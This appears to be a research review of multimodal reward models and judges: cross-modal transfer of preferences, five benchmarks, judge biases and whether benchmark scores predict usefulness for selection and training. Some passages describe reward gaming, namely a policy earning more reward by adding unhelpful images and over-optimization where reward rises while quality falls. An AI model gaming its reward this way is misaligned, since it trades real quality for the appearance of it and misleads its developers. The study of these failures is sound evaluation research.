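The dataset comparison for BaseReward is a cleaner test because Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each dataset, and several datasets contained only text. The table shows accuracy in two categories of Multimodal RewardBench and one category of VL-RewardBench.

| Training data | Questions about images | Safety | Hallucination |
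|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (text) | 83.0% | 94.7% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 (text) | 85.6% | 85.4% | 57.6% |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs (text) | 85.8% | 60.2% | 62.6% |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 79.5% | 81.7% | 92.4% |
| MMPR (images) | 84.0% | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| R1-Reward's data (images) | 84.1% | 38.2% | 78.4% |

Reward models trained only on text preferences judged short answers to questions about images as well as models trained on image preferences did. The base model could already interpret images, and training on text preferences seems to have been enough to teach it to score answers about them. The text-trained models also did well on mathematics, with 73% to 77% accuracy, compared with 75% for models trained on MMPR and 79% for those trained on R1-Reward's data.

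Hallucination pairs are an exception. The text-trained models were about 30 points less accurate on them than the models trained on RLAIF-V or MMPR. RLAIF-V shares some pairs with the benchmark, but that overlap probably accounts for less than 10 points of the gap. To judge these pairs, a reward model has to notice that one object in a long description is missing from the image, and text preferences give it no practice at this.

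### Do safety preferences carry over?

Safety preferences are good candidates for transfer because a model can often recognize dangerous advice from the text alone. With MSRL, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench rose from 84.3% to 96.4%, while its accuracy on questions about images rose only from 87.3% to 88.6%.

But these safety pairs are a poor measure of judgment. In the BaseReward experiments, accuracy on them ranged from 60.2% to 94.7% for the text datasets in the table and from 38.2% to 97.7% for the image datasets. Length bias may explain some of this spread, as it seems to have done for the caption-trained reward models of Li, Fan and colleagues. A model may score much higher on these pairs if it learns a length preference that happens to match the labels.

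A reward model also can't learn from text preferences to recognize a danger that appears only in an image. If someone photographs two cleaning products and asks whether to mix them, the reward model has to read the labels on the bottles before it can apply what it learned about chemical safety.

### Judging answers and judging pictures

Jin and colleagues tested transfer across more media by training the same base model on different parts of their data. The table shows accuracy on their benchmark, counting ties. Because of the ties, picking a winner at random would be right only about 41% to 48% of the time, depending on the task.

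| Task | Trained on text | Trained on answers about images | Trained on generated images and video | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74.3% | 74.5% | 52.3% | 75.3% |
| Answers about images | 54.7% | 59.6% | 45.8% | 60.2% |
| Answers about video | 66.4% | 66.8% | 51.5% | 68.9% |
| Answers about audio | 69.8% | 69.8% | 59.4% | 70.6% |
| Generated images | 45.4% | 41.5% | 58.9% | 58.4% |
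| Generated video | 43.9% | 48.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Generated audio | 56.0% | 61.3% | 56.9% | 64.0% |

The text-trained model's accuracy depended more on the kind of output it judged than on the kind of input. It judged written answers about video and audio nearly as well as the model trained on all the data, but it did about as well as guessing on generated images and video. Preferences about generated images also transferred poorly to judging written answers.

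This makes sense because written answers share many criteria, whatever their subject. An answer should address the question, give enough information and avoid contradicting itself. A generated picture, however, needs natural anatomy, plausible lighting and good composition, and text preferences contain no examples of these.

Jin and colleagues found the same division when they compared many reward models and AI judges. Models that were good at judging answers about one medium tended to be good at the others, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 among text, image and video understanding. Correlations among the tasks with generated images, video and 3D objects were mostly 0.7 to 0.8. General ability could explain some of this pattern, since stronger models tend to do better at everything.

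### Video and sound

MSRL also improved the judgment of videos and generated images. Compared with training on multimodal preferences only, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.6% to 85.5% on answers about video, from 68.3% to 81.4% on one test of generated video, and from 70.2% to 75.7% on generated images. It is unknown how much of these gains came from training on text, because the caption and multimodal steps included examples of all these tasks, and Wang, Huo and colleagues left out individual steps only in the VL-RewardBench experiment.

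Kong and colleagues varied the media in the training data for the 3-billion-parameter version of Omni-RRM, their generative reward model. Each training pair consists of two written answers. The first row shows the base model before training.

| Training data | Image test | Video test | Audio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 58.1% | 58.7% |
| Audio | 52.4% | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Video and audio | 53.0% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
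| Images and audio | 55.7% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Images, video and audio | 58.5% | 67.4% | 65.1% |

Training on audio preferences alone raised accuracy on video by 7.7 points, and adding video preferences to image and audio preferences raised it by only 0.4 points. The model must have learned something general about comparing answers. But training without image preferences did not improve accuracy on the image test.

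Most of the other differences are a point or two, so the table is weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that every medium helps every other.

Neither study shows that training on another medium makes a reward model rely more on the audio when it judges answers. Jin and colleagues' text-trained model scored 69.8% on answers about audio, but they did not report a test with the recordings removed, so the model may have judged many answers from their wording. Kong and colleagues' audio test uses synthetic speech, so a model that can recognize the words has nearly all the information it needs.

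### From images back to text

In experiments by Jin and colleagues, a model trained on answers about images was as good at judging text answers as a model trained on text, though the image-trained model had about twice as many training pairs. Omni-RRM was trained only on images, video and audio, yet its scores on a text preference test rose from 67.6% to 69.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 63.5% to 68.6% for the 3-billion-parameter version.

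Zhang, Yang and colleagues found no such benefit when they added image preferences to a large set of text preferences. The two results are compatible because a model with no training as a judge can learn the basics of judging from answers about images, but one that has already learned them from text has little to gain from image preferences on text tasks.

### Similar skills, different preferences

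If training on text improves a reward model's score on an image benchmark, judging text and judging images must have something in common, but people may still want different things from the two media. Suppose people's preferences in a new medium match their text preferences on 80% of pairs and reverse on the other 20%. A reward model that predicts text preferences with 90% accuracy on both groups would be right on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of pairs in the new medium. Guessing would be right on 50%, so the model would do much better than chance while getting 90% of the reversed pairs wrong.

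Current benchmarks would reveal little about whether people prefer different answers when listening than when reading, because many of their pairs differ in correctness. A miscounted object or a false statement makes an answer worse either way. Preferences are more likely to differ over length, level of detail and tone, which a benchmark made up mostly of pairs with factual errors hardly tests.

The audio test of Kong and colleagues can't detect whether listeners and readers prefer different responses, because it keeps the labels of people who read them. If listeners would have chosen differently, the benchmark would count a model that predicted their choices as wrong. Broukhim and colleagues' comparison of readers and listeners doesn't establish how often this would happen.

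Poor transfer is equally hard to interpret. A text-trained reward model may do no better than chance on generated images because people judge pictures by different standards, or because the model never learned to detect flaws such as a six-fingered hand. To find out whether people's preferences differ between text and images, researchers have to ask them to judge the same content in both.

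## Do benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is?

A benchmark score is a reasonable guide to usefulness when reward models differ widely in ability. It helps much less in choosing between models with similar scores, because those models can be good at different things. The benchmark's response pairs may also differ from the responses a developer needs to judge.

### What the five benchmarks test

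Each benchmark measures how often a reward model or AI judge agrees with the labels on preference pairs. Two different benchmarks share the name *Omni-RewardBench*, one by Jin and colleagues and the other by Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026).

| Benchmark | Pairs | What the judge compares |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | Answers about images, mostly to detect hallucinations |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | Answers about images in six areas, including knowledge, reasoning and safety |
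| MMRB2 | 4,000 | Generated images, edited images, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning |
| Omni-RewardBench (Jin et al.) | 3,725 | Text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, judged by a written preference |
| Omni-RewardBench (Chan et al.) | 1,375 | Answers to questions that combine sound with pictures or video |

Even within one benchmark, some pairs test judgment better than others. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had one model write ten answers to each exam or mathematics question. They paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model so that differences in style between models couldn't reveal which was right. They paid experts $250 an hour to check the answers, and dropped 40% of the pairs because the experts found flawed reasoning behind the right answer.

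The same benchmark has 508 pairs that test for social bias, with questions such as "Is this person rich or poor?" The preferred response is always "unclear", so a reward model can get all of these pairs right by favoring that word without using the picture. This helps explain how two similar heads that Li, Fan and colleagues trained could score 99.8% and 18.7% on these pairs.

The responses in Jin and colleagues' benchmark are short, averaging 133 tokens, and each judge evaluates each pair only once. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* found the same two weaknesses in VideoRewardBench.

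### How current models score

In February 2025, the best judges that Yasunaga and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72% on Multimodal RewardBench. A year later, Wizwand's online tracker, *Multimodal Reward Modeling on Multimodal RewardBench*, listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 85.4%. On VL-RewardBench, the trained reward model DT2IT-MRM scored 83.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best general model on Jin and colleagues' benchmark, with 66.5%. That benchmark looks harder partly because it can count ties as a third possible answer.

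Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3% on MMRB2, while human annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of the pairs. The table shows some of Hu and colleagues' results.

| Judge | Generated images | Edited images | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
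| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

Most older scorers trained on human preferences did worse than Qwen3-VL-32B, an open general model. On generated images, HPSv2 scored 54.7%, PickScore 58.6%, UnifiedReward 59.8% and HPSv3 60.2%. The exception was EditReward, a scorer for edited images, which scored 67.2% on edits of a single image, compared with 66.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

Preference training still helped UnifiedReward and EditReward, which each scored 9.4 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they both started from. Hu and colleagues suggest that some scorers fell behind because they learned from the output of older image generators.

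Newer trained judges have caught up with Gemini 3 Pro on MMRB2. Kumar and colleagues trained a judge that scores 77.0% while activating only 3 billion parameters per token. Its 0.7-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is within the margin of error for 4,000 pairs. Before training, the model chose the first response about twice as often as the second, so they rewarded it for choosing the same response when the two responses were swapped.

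In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 9-billion-parameter judges to write weighted criteria for each prompt before scoring the images. The judges scored 72.0% on MMRB2's generated images and 75.4% on its edited ones. Such criteria also help general models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.1% on generated images without them and 78.9% with them, according to Wizwand's *Text-to-image preference evaluation on MM-RewardBench T2I 2*.

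Scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, even for the same task. Kan and colleagues' editing judge scored 75.4% on MMRB2, 46.4% on a second editing benchmark and 85.6% on a third. Rankings can also change between benchmarks. EditReward outscored Qwen3-VL-8B on MMRB2, 67.2% to 61.7%, on slightly different sets of edits, but trailed it in *GEditBench v2* (2026), 67.4% to 73.1%.

A score can also be too high because the model trained on the test data. *D&A* (2026) used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, to judge how well robots perform tasks. Its method separates describing the robot's behavior from assessing it. This helped Gemini 4 Argon considerably on a new benchmark but not on an older one, and the researchers suspect that Google had trained the model on the older one. The evidence is indirect, since the method may suit the new benchmark better.

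### What an average hides

GPT-5 showed a strong bias toward responses with images when it judged MMRB2's visual reasoning pairs. Some responses reason in words alone, while others include a sketch or an edited picture. When a pair had one of each, GPT-5 picked the better response 88.2% of the time if that response contained an image, but only 38.9% of the time if it was text only.

We would get the same two figures if GPT-5 automatically chose the response with the image in 49% of these pairs and judged the rest with 77% accuracy. Its actual accuracy was similar, at 76% to 80%, when both responses were text only. GPT-5 can evidently judge this kind of reasoning, but it often chooses the response with an image regardless of which response reasons better.

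The gap between the two cases was 49.3 points for GPT-5, 27.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemma 3 27B almost always chose the response with an image, and was right only about 10% of the time when the better response was text only. A policy trained with such a judge could earn more reward by adding images that don't help.

Judges also did worse when both responses came from the same generator. On generated images, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. On mixed text and images, the gap for GPT-5 was 12.7 points. Two attempts by one model may differ only in a detail, whereas responses from different models often differ in overall quality. In best-of-N and reinforcement learning, a reward model normally compares responses from a single policy. Only about 57% of MMRB2's pairs come from the same generator,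 so its averages are probably somewhat too optimistic for these uses.

Visual reasoning was an exception. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both kinds of pair, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when both responses in a pair came from the same model.

Accuracy also varies with the prompts and criteria. Hu and colleagues found that the best judge reached 78.5% on images generated from one prompt collection, but no judge exceeded 66% on images from another. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 out of 1 at judging whether an edit followed the instruction, 0.60 on visual consistency and 0.45 on visual quality. Several smaller open models were better at judging visual quality.

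Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict hardly helps. When Hu and colleagues did this with nine verdicts, GPT and Gemini models gained only about 1 point and Qwen3-VL models gained nothing. Voting can remove random mistakes, but it can't remove a preference that affects every verdict.

### Judging sound and pictures together

Chan and colleagues tested whether judge models can combine audio and visual information. Eight models answered questions from four existing audio-visual benchmarks. Eight models then scored the answers with access to the correct ones, and graduate researchers checked the resulting preference pairs. A few models, including InternVL3-78B, were later tested as judges on pairs they had helped label, which may have given them an advantage.

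Chan and colleagues describe three types of failure and illustrate each with an example:

- Perception: a recording contained a drum beat, but Qwen-Omni-7B preferred an answer that matched it to a French horn. It thought the correct answer had misheard the recording.
- One modality dominating: a question asked whether the water in a recording was making a sound. The splashing was audible throughout, but the judge preferred an answer that said no because the video showed no splashes.
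- Failed fusion: a video showed a man and a puppy playing in the sea, while the soundtrack had waves and a woman's voice. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified everything correctly but decided that the sound and picture didn't match. It overlooked that a woman could be speaking off camera.

The researchers don't report how often each type occurs, so we can't tell which one causes the most errors.

They also compared omni-modal judges, which receive the recording, with judges that receive a written description of it. The table shows accuracy averaged over both orders of the responses. The last column comes from a separate test in which the judges had no information about the sound.

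| Judge | How it receives the sound | Accuracy | Without sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Directly | 83.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-Omni-7B | Directly | 74.0% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | Caption | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | Caption | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | Caption | 75.6% | 62.9% |

Judges given captions instead of recordings did about as well as omni-modal judges of similar size, and better captions improved their accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the captions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 83.1%, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's. However, no model was tested with both recordings and captions, so differences in general ability may obscure how much accuracy is lost when text replaces a recording.

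A strong judge also doesn't need to listen much to do well on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 3.1 points without the sound and 5.2 points without the pictures, so it could evidently judge most pairs from either one, perhaps with help from the wording of the answers. Chan and colleagues didn't report a test with both removed, which would show how well a judge can do from the wording alone.

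The results also depend on whether judges compare answers in pairs or score each one separately. With separate scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 83.8% to 71.9% and Qwen-Omni-7B from 74.0% to 54.8%, while Ola-7B rose slightly to 75.8% and ranked first among omni-modal judges. A developer who needs separate scores for reinforcement learning could pick the wrong judge by relying on the pairwise ranking.

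### Evidence that scores predict selection

Hu and colleagues checked whether judges with higher MMRB2 scores are better at best-of-N selection. They chose a separate test for each of the four tasks and had a strong and a weaker model each generate eight responses to every prompt. Seven AI judges then each picked a winner from the eight through a knockout tournament. For every task and model, the correlation between a judge's MMRB2 accuracy and the quality of the responses it picked was above 0.8.

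The gains could be large. When GPT-5 chose the outputs, the image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o improved from 32% to 45% on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems.

Seven judges are too few to measure a correlation precisely. An observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97. The pattern across all four tasks makes a very low value unlikely, but the same few judges produced all the results.

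Chan and colleagues ran a similar test with up to 16 responses from MiniCPM-o-2.6. The correlation was 0.94 on OmniBench and 0.72 on DailyOmni, so benchmark scores accounted for about 88% and 52% of the variation between judges (the squares of the correlations). OmniBench is more closely related to their benchmark than DailyOmni is, and supplied about a fifth of its questions. They also deliberately picked judges from different parts of their ranking, which makes a high correlation more likely.

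Li, Fan and colleagues report similar evidence for VL-RewardBench from earlier research, which found a correlation above 0.9 between generative judges' scores on the benchmark and their best-of-N results on MMMU-Pro.

### Evidence that they don't

In October 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues found that benchmark rank did not predict best-of-16 rank among their own reward models. Their 8B head beat their 2B head by more than 5 points on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On 500 hard questions, the 8B head also chose better among a 2B policy's answers (76.2% to 74.2%), but the 2B head chose better among an 8B policy's answers (77.6% to 74.0%), so no single score can predict both rankings.

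The untrained scorer that picks the most probable answer got 56.9% on VL-RewardBench, about 11 points less than either head, yet its accuracy on the 8B policy's answers fell between theirs. Gaps of 2 to 4 points on 500 questions could be partly chance, but if the benchmark measured the same skill, a scorer 11 points behind should have done clearly worse on the policy's answers.

### How both findings can be right

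The studies compared different kinds of scorers. Hu et al. and Chan et al. used general models with a wide range of abilities. A model that can solve a visual reasoning problem is likely to do well both on the benchmark and at selecting solutions, so the two correlate strongly. Li, Fan et al. mainly compared small heads on similar frozen models, where the choice of training pairs made one head better at some tasks and worse at others.

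The correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Suppose the quality of a judge's selections depends on its benchmark score plus other factors, whose combined effect has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the judges' benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation will be 0.94. If that standard deviation is 1 point, the correlation will be only 0.32, although the benchmark is just as informative about each judge. Benchmark scores are therefore a much more reliable guide for choosing between judges with 60% and 76% accuracy than between judges with 67% and 68%.

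A reward model's usefulness also depends on the candidate responses. In Li, Fan and colleagues' comparison with majority voting, reward models helped only when the policy often repeated the same wrong answer, and a benchmark score does not measure whether a developer's policy does that.

Benchmark pairs can also make rare mistakes look less important than they are. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses have a flaw, and the reward model always scores flawed responses above sound ones. Only 9.5% of random pairs would contain one flawed and one sound response, so the reward model can still have high accuracy. But best-of-16 would pick a flawed response 56% of the time, and best-of-64 would do so 96% of the time, because a single flawed candidate is enough to displace all the sound ones.

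Using a reward model to select responses can make results worse, even when the model has high accuracy on new pairs from its own dataset. This happened on MM-Vet with Li, Wen and colleagues' ordinary RLHF-V reward model. They reported the result only for selection among 64 responses, so it is unclear whether choosing among fewer would have helped.

### From selection to training

Training can exploit a reward model's mistakes even more than best-of-N can, because it makes flawed responses more common. When the reward keeps rising but real quality stops improving or falls, researchers call it over-optimization. Li, Fan and colleagues cite several text studies in which this happened, and another study in which policies trained on equally accurate reward models performed quite differently.

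The researchers also tested training on a reward model's choices in the DPO experiment where labels from checking programs brought no clear benefit. The 2B policy wrote responses to 500 prompts for each of four tasks. For each prompt, the response that their 8B head scored highest became the preferred one, and the response it scored lowest became the rejected one. They then trained the policy on these 2,000 pairs with DPO. The control was again a copy trained on random pairs.

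| Policy | Captions mentioning an absent object | Share of object mentions that were wrong | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Trained on the head's choices | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |
| Trained on random pairs | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |

By the first measure, training on the head's choices looks clearly better than training on random pairs, but the captions also became 7% shorter, which leaves less room for mistakes. The share of wrong mentions, which doesn't fall just because a caption is shorter, was almost the same for both trained policies. On mathematics problems, the policy trained on the head's choices scored 52.8%, down from 54.6%, a drop that could be chance.

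This experiment trained the policy too lightly to show whether heavy training would cause over-optimization. DPO's loss starts at about 0.69 and ended between 0.64 and 0.68, so the policy had hardly changed. The researchers also tried seven ways of fine-tuning an image generator on 640 of its own pictures. None produced a detectable improvement on difficult prompts, although one of their heads had improved results by 5.4 points when it picked the best of 12 pictures. A reward model that helps select outputs can therefore fail to improve the generator through training.

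Reinforcement learning had a larger effect in the experiments of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, where both BaseReward and R1-Reward improved performance in conversation but slightly worsened it in mathematics. A developer would not have foreseen that trade-off from either model's average on VL-RewardBench or Multimodal RewardBench.

Comparing a policy only before and after training can also miss the point where more training starts to do harm. Developers can find that point by saving the policy at regular intervals and testing each version with a measure that the reward model didn't influence, such as human ratings. *RationalRewards* (2026), for example, tests image editors on separate editing benchmarks after reinforcement learning. If the reward keeps rising while the independent results fall, developers can stop training and return to an earlier version.
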